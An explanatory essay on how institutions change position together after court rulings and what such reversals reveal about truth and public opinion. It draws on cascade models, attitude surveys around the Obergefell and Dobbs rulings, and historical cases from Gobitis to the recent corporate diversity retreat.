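In May 2025 a club member could have cited the rule changes announced by football, cricket and netball organisations as evidence about what is right ("they can't all be wrong") or about public opinion ("the country has made up its mind"). Both inferences depend on why the organisations changed their rules at about the same time. Researchers have also tested the claim about public opinion more directly, by surveying people before and after major rulings.

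### Why institutions change position together

Legal risk is the most obvious reason. If a company's lawyers advise after a ruling that its old policy invites claims, the company will probably drop the policy whatever its managers think of it. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, call this pressure coercive. They say organisations also become alike through mimetic processes, in which organisations copy one another, usually because they are unsure what to do, and normative processes, in which members of a profession carry the same standards from one employer to the next. They wanted to explain why managers who set out to change their organisations make them increasingly similar.

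Several of these processes can happen at once. Walmart, McDonald's, Meta and Target cut back their diversity programmes between November 2024 and January 2025. McDonald's said it had considered the Supreme Court's Harvard ruling, which was about university admissions, and had compared its approach with that of other companies reviewing their programmes. An observer could learn much from these announcements about the advice large companies were getting, but very little about whether diversity programmes work.

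Copying can be sensible even for an organisation that has no wish to fit in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this with a simple model of a cascade, a run of decisions in which later actors copy earlier ones. Suppose that companies decide in turn whether to adopt a policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time, and each can see what earlier companies did but not why. The first company follows its evidence. The second can work out what that evidence was. If its own evidence agrees, it does the same, and if not, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin. When the first two have both adopted the policy, the third should adopt it even if its own evidence is unfavourable. Its decision then reveals nothing about its evidence, so the fourth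 company and every later one are in the same position as the third.

Cascades start quickly in this model and often go wrong. Even if each company's evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that a cascade begins within ten decisions is more than 99.9%. The companies have a 37% chance of settling on the wrong choice if each one's evidence is right 60% of the time, and still a 19% chance if it is right 75% of the time. A few hundred companies that pooled all their evidence would almost certainly choose correctly.

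A well-informed leader can make this worse. If the company with the best evidence decides first, everyone else copies it at once and their own evidence goes unused. A supreme court is often in this position, because most organisations reasonably assume that the justices understand the law better than they do. That is a good reason to follow the court on the law. But if organisations also follow it on a question they know more about, such as how a rule works in their own sport, the public loses the benefit of their knowledge.

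Real cascades are rarely so complete. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note that people who watch one another can also pool their information efficiently. Cascades are also fragile. In one New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers planting a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Conformity lasts longer when it rests on penalties. A company that fears being sued will keep its new policy for as long as the law stands, even if nobody there was ever persuaded, whereas one that copied its rivals may drop the policy after one piece of bad news. How long a reversal lasts is therefore poor evidence of how many people believe in it.

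People may also have been hiding what they thought. Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions that seem inevitable in hindsight surprise nearly everyone. Kuran had presented the theory at a conference in March 1988, before Eastern Europe's communist governments fell. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on those events, argues that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

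The same mechanism can work among companies. Imagine ten that privately dislike a policy, each willing to drop it once enough others have. One will act alone, two will act once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first company drops the policy and nobody follows. Now suppose a court ruling makes one of the cautious pair slightly braver, so that it needs only one other company to go first. It drops the policy too, which makes two, and the other eight follow one after another. All ten have reversed their position without changing their minds about the policy. In other cases, companies that liked the old policy may keep quiet about it after the ruling. An outsider who sees only the announcements can't tell whether companies disliked the policy all along or are now hiding their support for it.

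### How much ten endorsements are worth

Endorsements are much weaker evidence when organisations copy a ruling than when they judge independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false (odds of 1 to 1), and ten organisations endorse it. Each was 1.5 times as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. (This likelihood ratio matches the 60% accuracy in the cascade example, because 60 divided by 40 is 1.5.) If all ten judged independently, each endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, giving odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If all ten merely followed one ruling, their endorsements add nothing to it, and the odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

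Most real cases fall in between. If seven organisations followed the ruling and three reached the same conclusion through their own reviews, the ruling and the three reviews make four separate judgements, and the probability is about 84%. In the 1992 model, ten adoptions in a row are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because the second company may have tossed a coin and the other eight may have copied.

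| How the ten organisations decided | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| All ten judged independently | 57.7 | 98% |
| Three judged independently, seven followed the ruling | 5.1 | 84% |
| They decided in turn and a cascade began after two | 1.7 | 63% |
| All ten followed the ruling | 1.5 | 60% |

These figures rest on several assumptions, including that the ruling is no more reliable than any other judgement, which is wrong for a question of law. If the court was ten times as likely to adopt its reading when that reading was correct as when it was wrong, the ruling alone gives a 91% probability that the reading is correct, and the ten followers still add nothing. The justices in *For Women Scotland* left the fairness of women's sport undecided, so their ruling should barely move the odds on that question.

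The starting odds also matter a great deal. If a claim has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, because years of research count against it, one endorsement of this strength raises the chance to about 0.15%, and ten independent ones raise it to about 5%. A parent who hears that a health agency now suspects a vaccine needs to know how strong the earlier evidence was as well as who has changed position.

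The independent row of the table also assumes that the organisations did not share mistakes. Two governing bodies that never spoke to each other may both have relied on the same small study of athletes, and if the study is wrong, both bodies are wrong. Their agreement is then stronger evidence than one endorsement but weaker than two independent ones. Finally, the calculation leaves out organisations that considered the question and decided not to change, which are easy to miss because they seldom announce their decision. If there were five of them, deciding independently and on equally good evidence, the 98% would fall to 88%.

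Nobody can measure these ratios precisely for a real reversal, so an assistant should not give users a percentage calculated this way. The calculation is useful for showing what to look for. Three organisations that did their own reviews, used different data and published their reasons can be better evidence than fifty that cite the same judgment.

### How slowly opinion usually moves

A ruling can change the law in a day. A regulation takes longer to draft but also usually changes people's obligations on a fixed date, and a run of corporate decisions may last a few months. American opinion on same-sex marriage, by contrast, changed over decades. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise such marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 60% in May 2015, or less than two percentage points a year on average. The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide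 a month later.

Researchers still disagree about what drove the rise. Younger generations are more favourable to gay people, but the change was too fast for generational turnover to explain all of it. Lee and Mutz (2018) point out that most polls question different people each time, so they don't show why opinion moved. To test three explanations, they used a survey that returned to the same people between 2008 and 2016. *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion (2018)* argues that activists gave people new criteria for judging marriage policy by repeating their arguments, and that most people probably did not change their underlying view of gay relationships. Just after the ruling, the University of Virginia reported that the psychologist Erin Westgate had found a broader shift, with both conscious and unconscious bias against lesbians and gay men falling in every demographic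 group.

Gradual change in polls is much better evidence about public opinion than a burst of institutional announcements, because pollsters ask people what they think instead of inferring it from their employers' policies. But it doesn't show that the majority is right. Majorities have held mistaken views for centuries, and people can adopt a view because others hold it even when opinion changes slowly. The new arguments that persuaded people may be good, but an assistant has to assess them on their merits, because the number of people they persuaded is only weak evidence of their quality.

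### The marriage ruling and perceived norms

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used the 2015 ruling to separate people's own attitudes from perceived norms, their beliefs about what others think. Their study, *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), began with an experiment before the ruling. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports 1,673 participants. Some read an invented expert opinion that the court would very probably legalise same-sex marriage, and others read that it very probably would not. Those led to expect legalisation thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were more favourable to it themselves.

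Tankard and Paluck then followed a different group of 1,063 people through the real ruling, surveying them five times between March and late July 2015. Right after the decision, participants were markedly more likely to believe that Americans supported same-sex marriage and that support would keep growing. This change was still there weeks later and appeared among both liberals and conservatives, but participants' own attitudes did not change. A separate dataset, in which different people answered before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern.

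Tankard's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, is that people's opinions are tied to their other views, including religious ones. "There's a lot holding opinions in place," she said. Beliefs about other people's opinions have fewer such ties, and most of us know little first-hand about what a whole country thinks, so a prominent ruling can easily shift our estimate.

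The survey can't show that the judgment itself caused the shift. Everyone in the country could hear about the ruling, so there was no comparison group, and it came out during Pride month in 2015. Celebrations filled the streets and the White House was lit in rainbow colours. People may have raised their estimate of public support because of the ruling or because of the crowds, and the study could not separate the two effects. The experiment avoids this problem, but its result on personal attitudes did not reappear when the court actually ruled, which is a reason to treat that result with caution.

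### The abortion ruling and the reaction to it

The Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision of 24 June 2022, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, provided a better test because most Americans disagreed with it. If people infer public opinion from the Court's rulings, *Dobbs* should have lowered their estimates of support for legal abortion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, found that those estimates rose.

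Researchers surveyed 2,133 people in April 2022, before a draft of the abortion decision leaked on 2 May. They surveyed the same people again from 13 May, along with 5,000 new ones, and once more from 27 June, three days after the final ruling, along with another 5,107. Between the second and third surveys, perceived public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among the people surveyed repeatedly and by 2.0 points across the separate samples. The shift is small, but it is about a third of the rise in actual support over the previous decade.

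Personal attitudes changed little. Moral opposition to abortion stayed the same in both sets of data. Support for legal access rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples, against the direction of the ruling, but did not change significantly among the people questioned repeatedly. The court had more influence on narrower legal questions. After the leak, the share saying the court should overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established the right to abortion, rose by 3.0 points among the people questioned repeatedly and 6.4 points in the separate samples. Republicans accounted for the increase.

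*Dobbs* was about a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. People were asked at what week a fetus is "viable, that is, a human life". Before the ruling, their average answer was slightly above 15 weeks, and afterwards it was slightly below, with a fall of about one week in the repeated group. Doctors usually put viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, at around 23 or 24 weeks, and the court had not announced any medical discovery. The question is badly worded because it combines a medical fact with a moral judgement. Still, the result suggests that a number in a legal case can influence people's answers to a question that the case did nothing to settle.

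Clark and colleagues think people took their idea of public opinion more from the reaction to *Dobbs* than from the court. Of 21 polls they found from around that time, 20 showed strong support for abortion rights, and news coverage mentioned only those 20. Just after the ruling, around four million tweets engaged with polls showing majority support. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, they compare this with 2015, when the ruling and the public celebrations pointed the same way. The explanation fits both cases, but they can't establish it, because people who heard about the leak on social media were already more supportive of abortion rights, and the survey doesn't show whether social media changed anyone's idea of public opinion. They also didn't ask about perceived norms until after the leak, so their figures would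 not show any change the leak had already caused in people's estimates.

*Governing Reproduction* (Fornaro, 2026), a doctoral thesis, used an experiment to test whether reading about *Dobbs* changed views on abortion. In February 2023, half of 1,536 American adults read a passage about the decision before answering questions on abortion in seven circumstances, and the other half read it afterwards. Reading it first had no consistent effect on what people thought or on what they believed other Americans thought. A few small effects, such as slightly lower personal support for abortion after rape, appeared only after Fornaro adjusted for other characteristics, and a study with so many outcomes will usually produce a few by chance.

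The null result is weaker evidence against Clark and colleagues than it may seem. By February 2023 nearly everyone had heard of *Dobbs*, so Fornaro measured the effect of a reminder eight months after the ruling, not the effect of the news. The passage also combined the ruling with facts about the justices' politics and the drawing of electoral districts, which could have pushed readers in different directions. Among people who thought the court represented the country, those who read the passage gave lower estimates of public support for some kinds of abortion. That makes sense, since people should infer more about public opinion from a court they see as representative. But Fornaro asked whether the court represented the country only after people had read the passage, which may have affected their answers.

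Fornaro's thesis also reports that people on average underestimated how many Americans supported access to abortion, and that those who called themselves pro-life underestimated it most. Perceived norms can therefore be wrong before a ruling as well as after it. The rise that Clark and colleagues found may have made people's beliefs more accurate, whereas a ruling that shifted beliefs the other way would have made the underestimate worse.

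The court's reputation changed far more than opinion on abortion did. Clark and colleagues found that Democrats' rating of its legitimacy fell by about 11 percentage points between April and late June 2022, while Republicans' rating rose. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson, 2024) compared surveys that asked three questions about the court. The share of people who gave no supportive answer to any of them was 25.5% in March 2021, 45% in July 2022 and 40.7% in February 2023. Each survey questioned different people, so Gibson could not follow individuals, but the loss of support lasted beyond the first few weeks. After a ruling, the public may think less of the court instead of adopting its position.

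### Laws and attitudes over several years

Surveys taken within weeks of a ruling can miss slower effects. Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues (2019) studied anti-gay bias over 12 years, using answers from about one million visitors to Project Implicit, a website that measures people's biases. McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) explains that they compared trends before and after each state legalised same-sex marriage. Bias had already been stable or falling, and after legalisation it fell at roughly twice the earlier rate. But bias rose after the Supreme Court's ruling in the 15 states that had not already legalised same-sex marriage.

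The data are weak evidence that people accept a change from their own state and resent one from Washington. Judges had ordered legalisation in Massachusetts, the first state, and in many later ones, so the comparison isn't between voters and courts. The 15 remaining states were also already more conservative, and Hehman suggested that support there may not yet have reached a tipping point. Visitors to Project Implicit choose to take its tests, and those who came after a widely reported ruling may have differed from those who came before.

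The direction of cause is also uncertain. States legalise same-sex marriage partly because attitudes are changing, and a state where attitudes are about to change faster may legalise it first. Hehman said that the researchers had some evidence that the laws caused the change, but that the effect could go both ways. Pacific Standard's headline, *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia*, states the causal claim as fact, although the article quotes the researchers as saying that attitudes and legislation "may be mutually reinforcing".

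European data suggest something similar. *Same-Sex Marriage and Attitudes Toward Sexual Minorities* reports that after a country legally recognised same-sex relationships, people became 3.6 percentage points more likely to agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, about a third of the ten-point rise over the whole period. The increase appeared only after the laws took effect, which makes it less likely that an existing shift in attitudes produced both the laws and the increase. Some other event at the same time, such as a long public campaign for the law, could still account for part of it.

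Foreign rulings may have a different effect. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) compared Israelis' survey answers before and after news of the American marriage decision, and found that attitudes towards homosexuality became more hostile, most of all among women. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a research review, describes a theory with four possible outcomes: the public may move towards the new law, turn against it, split further apart or stay where it was. Each of the studies above fits at least one of these outcomes, so the theory is more useful for listing possibilities than for predicting what will happen next.

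The short-term and long-term results can both be right. A ruling may have no effect on attitudes after a month and still change them over ten years, as people get used to married gay neighbours or gradually adopt what they take to be the common view. A proper test would follow the same large group of people from a few months before a ruling to several years after it, and nobody has yet done this. Most of this research is also about two American disputes in which people had unusually firm opinions. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* (2023) is closer in subject to *For Women Scotland*, but it reports an association, which can't show whether laws changed attitudes or the reverse.

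### What an assistant can infer about opinion

The evidence doesn't justify treating an institutional reversal as a change in public opinion. In the two cases researchers followed most closely, personal attitudes barely changed in the weeks around the ruling. If a user asks whether most people now agree with a court, the assistant should look for surveys, give their dates and say whether they were taken before or after the ruling. If it finds none, it should say that public opinion after the ruling is unknown. It can report that many organisations have changed their policies, but it would be guessing if it said that society has moved on.

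A reversal is better evidence that perceived norms have changed, although an assistant can't safely infer from the ruling alone which way they moved. People thought support for same-sex marriage was higher after the marriage decision than before it, and they thought the same about support for abortion rights after *Dobbs*, although the first ruling expanded rights and the second removed them. Both rulings drew a large and visible public response in favor of those rights. A user in May 2025 who said that "everyone" now agreed with the UK Supreme Court, or that "everyone" was outraged, may have been describing their own newspaper or social media feed.

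People also learn what others think from the assistant. In earlier work, Tankard and Paluck identify three sources of this information: other people's behaviour, summaries of what a group believes, and signals from institutions. An assistant that tells millions of users that most people accept a ruling is giving them a summary, whether or not it has any figures. People tend to act on perceived norms, so users who disagree might keep quiet because they believe they are alone, and their silence would then make a false summary look more accurate. Careless wording about public opinion can have this effect even if the assistant never gives its own opinion.

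### What an assistant can infer about truth

To judge whether a claim is true, the assistant should count separate judgements rather than announcements. It can check whether an organisation examined the question itself, whether it published its reasons, and whether it decided before or after the event that set off the reversal. An organisation that cites a ruling to explain a new policy provides evidence only of why it acted. A medical association that changes its advice after reviewing new trials provides evidence about the claim itself, and that evidence is stronger if a second association in another country reviews different trials and agrees.

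In the weeks after a reversal, a search may return dozens of pages with the same conclusion, many of them from law firms, trade bodies and news sites summarising a single document. A model that gives weight to repetition would count them as separate sources. An assistant should trace each page to what it relies on, and count pages based on the same judgment or press release as one source.

An assistant that just adopted the institutional answer would join the cascade and pass that answer on to a very large audience. Some officials and managers who use the assistant might take its answer as independent support for a decision it had copied from their colleagues. In the 1992 model, publishing even a little independent information helps. When companies' private evidence is right 75% of the time, their chance of settling on the correct choice is 81%. That chance rises to 86% if one more piece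 of evidence of the same quality becomes public for every thousand decisions, and to 98% with ten such pieces per thousand. An assistant that sets out the studies and arguments behind a claim makes such evidence easier to find and lets users judge it for themselves.

The football, cricket and netball announcements that the club member raised added nothing to the Supreme Court's judgment on what the Equality Act means, because the judgment was strong enough by itself. But the judgment added almost nothing on whether excluding trans women from women's sport is fair. Cricket had barred them from its top women's teams months earlier, and World Netball had relied on its own reading of the research in 2024. Those earlier decisions may deserve some weight, depending on how good the research was and how much of it the two sports shared, but they deserved the same weight before the judgment as after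 it.

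## How long abrupt reversals have lasted

A club that rebuilds its changing rooms after a ruling, or a company that scraps a programme, is assuming that the new position will last. Past reversals give an assistant some basis for judging that assumption, provided it separates the point of law from the changes people expected to follow. For example, the US Supreme Court's ruling against school segregation has stood since 1954, but it changed almost nothing in Southern classrooms for ten years.

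| Case | Trigger | Speed | Who moved | Who resisted | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag salute, 1940 | Supreme Court lets schools expel pupils who refuse (*Gobitis*) | Days to months | School authorities, and mobs who misread the ruling | Jehovah's Witnesses, law reviews, much of the press | No, the court overruled it in 1943 |
| School segregation, 1954 | Supreme Court forbids it (*Brown*) | Up to 18 years in the South | Washington, D.C. and border states first | Southern governors, legislatures and many judges | Yes |
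| Death penalty, 1972 | Supreme Court strikes down existing laws (*Furman*) | Immediate | Courts, which lifted more than 600 death sentences | At least 35 state legislatures, Congress, California's voters | Only in part, as executions resumed in 1977 |
| Abortion, 1973 | Supreme Court finds a constitutional right (*Roe*) | Immediate in law | States with bans | Churches, campaigners, many legislatures | For 49 years |
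| Homosexuality as a diagnosis, 1973 | Vote by the American Psychiatric Association's board | One day, after three years of protest and debate | The profession | Psychoanalysts | Yes |
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | Supreme Court requires it nationwide (*Obergefell*) | Days | States that still banned it | A few county officials | Yes, so far |
| Abortion, 2022 | Supreme Court ends the constitutional right (*Dobbs*) | Days to weeks | States with bans ready | Medical associations, voters in several states | Yes, so far |
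| Race in university admissions, 2023 | Supreme Court rules against it (*Students for Fair Admissions*) | One admissions round | Selective universities | Few openly, though many sought other routes to a mixed intake | Yes, so far |
| Corporate diversity programmes, 2024–26 | Lawsuits, an election and federal orders | Months | Many large companies | Costco, Apple and most shareholders who voted | Too early to tell |

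Two of the seven rulings in the table were later overruled, but that share is far too high for rulings in general because the table lists famous cases. People remember *Gobitis* and *Roe* partly because the court overruled them, and *Brown* partly because the South fought it. The political scientist David Schultz counted 145 occasions between 1789 and 2020 on which the Supreme Court reversed its own constitutional precedents, out of more than 25,000 decisions. That rate, about 0.6%, is probably too low for controversial rulings, since most of the decisions were obscure and many had nothing to do with the Constitution. Still, an assistant that knows nothing else about a new Supreme Court holding should expect it to last.

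### Three years of compulsory flag salutes

In June 1940 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1, in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis*, that a Pennsylvania school could expel Lillian and William Gobitas, two Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag because they believed that saluting was idolatry. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing while France was falling to Germany, reasoned that a school could promote national unity through a general rule even if the rule burdened someone's faith. The court overruled the decision three years later.

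Bowman (2017) reports in *The Flag Salute Cases* that mobs attacked Witnesses in towns from Texas to Maine between the two rulings. One Southern sheriff, asked why he had let a crowd stone them, replied that they were traitors and that the Supreme Court had said so, though the Court had not called them traitors. In January 1942 West Virginia's board of education copied several paragraphs of Frankfurter's opinion into a rule that made the salute compulsory.

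In June 1942 three justices from the *Gobitis* majority, Black, Douglas and Murphy, wrote in a case about taxes on selling religious literature that *Gobitis* "was wrongly decided". Two new justices had joined the court or soon would. That October a lower federal court took the rare step of refusing to follow *Gobitis*, having counted four of the seven justices remaining from that case as opposed to it. The Supreme Court overruled *Gobitis* by 6 to 3 in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* in June 1943. Justice Harlan Stone's dissent in *Gobitis* had become law in three years. Boden points out in *The Supreme Court case that incited violence* that many dissents take decades to become law, if they ever do.

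Three of the eight justices in the majority in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), Black, Douglas and Murphy, felt uneasy about the decision at the time. Murphy drafted a dissent but didn't issue it. Douglas later explained that they had deferred to Frankfurter's reputation as a constitutional scholar. An outsider who treated the eight votes as independent judgements would have overestimated the support for the ruling, just as counting companies that copy one another overestimates their agreement.

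### The death penalty after *Furman*

Five justices struck down Georgia's death penalty law in June 1972, but only two of them thought the penalty itself was unconstitutional. The other three objected to how states selected who would die, which a legislature could fix by writing a better law. Some observers at the time predicted that the ruling would end capital punishment in the United States, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gregg v. Georgia*.

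Florida rewrote its death penalty law within five months of *Furman v. Georgia*, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *History Of The Death Penalty*. By July 1976 at least 35 states had new laws, Congress had passed one for fatal hijackings, and more than 460 people were under sentence of death. The lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregg v. Georgia* treated the new laws as the clearest sign that American society still accepted the penalty. It also cited polls showing support of 57% in December 1972 and 59% the following June. The court upheld Georgia's new law, which guided juries' choices, by 7 to 2. On the same day it struck down laws that made death mandatory for certain crimes. The court still objected to unguided juries, but it did not abolish the death penalty, as many people thought *Furman* had done.

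Harvard Law School's *The end of the death penalty* presents the view of the legal scholars Carol and Jordan Steiker that *Furman* itself caused the backlash, reviving a punishment that was losing public support. The rise in support in polls after the ruling fits this view. However, Gallup had measured support at 42% in 1966 and around 50% in early 1972, so some of the recovery came before the ruling. Violent crime was also rising, and politicians were already campaigning on it.

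### *Brown* and ten years of little change

*Brown v. Board of Education* was unanimous, and no later court has questioned its holding. In 1955 the justices told federal district judges to end segregation "with all deliberate speed" but set no deadline. Many of those judges lived among people who opposed desegregation. About a hundred Southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against the ruling. By 1957 Southern states had adopted at least 136 laws and constitutional amendments to preserve segregation, including one in Mississippi that made attending a desegregated school illegal.

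The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg reports in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that 1.2% of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy went to school with white children in the 1963–64 school year. By 1972–73, more than 91% did. *Southern Schools*, by Frankenberg, Siegel‐Hawley and colleagues, similarly reports that 98% of Black pupils in the South were still in all-Black schools ten years after *Brown*.

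Rosenberg credits Congress and the president with most of the eventual change. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the government withdraw federal money from schools that discriminated, but the threat had little force until a 1965 education law gave Southern schools a lot of federal money to lose. Holland (2004), in *Compliance with Brown v. Board of Education*, calls the 1965 law the most important single cause, because desegregation sped up sharply the following year. This probably gives the courts too little credit. In Rosenberg's figures, the largest jump, from 32% to 86%, came between 1968–69 and 1970–71, just after the Supreme Court demanded plans that would work immediately. The money and the stricter rulings seem to have worked together.

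A Black parent in Mississippi who asked in 1955 whether local schools were now open to all children needed to know that the state could no longer lawfully segregate the schools but was still doing so.

### Abortion law and medical opinion

The Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* by 7 to 2 in January 1973, and the ruling stood for 49 years, although in 1992 the court gave states more room to restrict abortion. In June 2022 five justices voted to overrule it. Thirteen states had already passed laws designed to ban most abortions if *Roe* fell, so the rules in some of them changed within days.

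The main medical associations did not base their positions on abortion on either *Roe* or *Dobbs*. The American Medical Association (AMA) relaxed its opposition to abortion in 1970, more than two years before *Roe*. After *Dobbs*, the AMA and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists condemned the ruling and continued to treat abortion as part of health care. They had no clinical reason to change their position, because the justices had decided a constitutional question and offered no new evidence about the procedure's safety.

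An assistant can rely on these associations much more for complication rates than for the claim that abortion is essential care, which includes a moral judgement. A smaller group of anti-abortion obstetricians welcomed *Dobbs*, and the two sides disagree mostly about the moral status of the fetus. A doctor in Texas in July 2022 needed to know that the clinical guidance for treating a miscarriage was still the same, even though the law had changed.

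### Two changes that lasted

On 15 December 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. No court or government had ordered this, and Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets*, write that no single discovery prompted it. Gay activists had begun disrupting the association's annual meetings in 1970, which led to three years of argument in journals, committees and conferences.

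Protest put the question on the agenda, but the relevant research was older. The psychiatrist Jack Drescher describes it in *Out of DSM* (2015). Psychiatrists had based their views on patients who sought help, and some theories relied on prisoners. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker instead compared the psychological test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men. The association's committee later defined mental disorders as conditions that regularly cause distress or generally impair a person's ability to function, and concluded that homosexuality does not meet that definition.

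Psychoanalysts who objected forced a vote of the membership, and 58% of about 10,000 voters upheld the board's decision. Opponents have since complained that science cannot be decided by a vote. The change was less complete than headlines suggested, because the association kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their attraction to the same sex, which gave therapists a reason to go on trying to convert them. It dropped the last version of that diagnosis in 1987. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its own list in 1990.

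*Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling, has lasted despite being decided by only 5 to 4. When it was issued, most states already allowed same-sex couples to marry, and public support had been rising for nearly two decades. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that would require states to recognise marriages performed elsewhere even if the ruling were overturned. Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who had refused to issue marriage licences, asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the ruling, and the Court declined in November 2025.

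### Race-conscious admissions and the corporate retreat

The 2023 admissions ruling affected universities unevenly. Black students made up about 13% of entering classes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the years before the ruling and 5% in 2024, while at Yale their share stayed at 14%.

The ruling did not cover employers. But *Trump's diversity crackdown reverberates through US boardrooms* (Kerber, Flowers and Jessop, 2026) reports that it encouraged lawyers to threaten companies over a range of diversity initiatives, and that many companies dropped or reviewed theirs before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump's 2025 executive orders separately restricted diversity programmes inside the federal government and among its contractors. The Justice Department has used those orders, along with a law against defrauding the government, to pursue individual firms.

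Four large settlements, totalling $93 million, followed in 2026. IBM agreed to pay $17 million in April, while denying wrongdoing. Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million in August (Law360, *Deloitte Strikes $21.5M Deal With Feds Over DEI Policies*), and Accenture agreed to pay $25 million in September (Law360, *Accenture Pays $25M To End DOJ's Suit Over DEI Practices*). In November, Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $29.5 million over claims that a bonus programme had discriminated against white workers (Miller, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5M to resolve racial bias claims*). Because the companies settled, no court decided whether their programmes were illegal.

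The best evidence on timing comes from companies' disclosures about how they choose directors. Kerber and colleagues report that 48% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, said in 2024 that they used some form of diversity criteria, compared with 23% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Nearly half were still disclosing such criteria in the year after the admissions ruling, so the election and the orders probably mattered more than the ruling. There were also other causes. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that required Nasdaq-listed companies to report on their boards' diversity, and large investors stopped pressing for diverse boards at around the same time.

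Board membership has hardly changed yet. Women and racial minorities held 49.3% of S&P 500 board seats in 2026, down from a record 49.6% in the two previous years. But their share of new appointments had fallen to 40% from a peak of 72% in 2021 and 2022. If appointments continue at that rate, their share of seats will fall as older directors retire.

Other counts differ because they measure different things. Human Resources Director's *U.S. boardrooms are rapidly dropping diversity rules. HR can't ignore the fallout* (2026) reports that most of the biggest US companies have made major changes to explicit diversity requirements. Hill's *DEI Isn't Dead* (2026) describes research finding that 80% of US organisations remain committed to workplace inclusion. In EHS Today's *Most Companies Still Committed to DEI* (2026), Joy Ohm of Catalyst, a non-profit that promotes women's advancement at work,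 says that diversity programmes are evolving rather than dying. Compliance officers surveyed for Appel's *ITM survey* (2026) said that some organisations were dropping programmes and others were keeping them.

A company can delete the word "diversity" from its annual report but keep the mentoring scheme the word referred to. *Corporate America's anti-woke retreat is reaching its limits* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune commentary, mentions companies asking which words create the most risk. Goldman Sachs dropped its rule that companies it takes public must have at least two diverse directors, citing legal developments, but told Reuters it still believes diversity improves its own performance. Neither the 12% nor the 80% measures how many companies only renamed their programmes. The first measures what firms are willing to print and the second what they are willing to tell a researcher, and it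 is easy for a firm to say it is "committed to inclusion".

Some companies openly refused to retreat from their diversity programmes. Costco's shareholders voted by more than 98% in January 2025 against a proposal that questioned its programme, and Apple's rejected a similar one by 97% a month later. Three such proposals at other annual meetings in 2026 won an average of 1.5% of the vote. Researchers detected no adverse reaction from investors or shoppers to companies that kept their policies, according to CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them*. A University of California, Berkeley study found that companies that cut back did no better financially, according to Colvin (2026), *Companies that roll back DEI don’t perform better financially, study says*. If these findings are right, market pressure will not lead either group to change course, and much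 will depend on enforcement.

Enforcement could change quickly, since a future president could revoke the executive orders in a day. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Henderson (2026), in *The Next Era of DEI*, a newsletter sympathetic to diversity programmes, expects them to open investigations rather than pass new laws. The admissions ruling would be much harder to undo than the orders. An assistant that tells a manager "the Supreme Court banned diversity programmes" misstates the law and misleads the manager about how permanent the current rules are.

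### What an observer could know in the first month

The size of the majority has been a poor guide to how long a ruling lasts. *Gobitis* had eight votes and lasted three years, while *Obergefell* had five and has lasted more than eleven. *Roe* had seven and was eventually overruled. Counting the votes for the particular claim at issue is more useful. Readers of the *Furman* opinions could see in July 1972 that only two justices wanted to abolish the death penalty outright. Likewise, the court's unanimity in *For Women Scotland* is weak evidence about disputes it did not decide.

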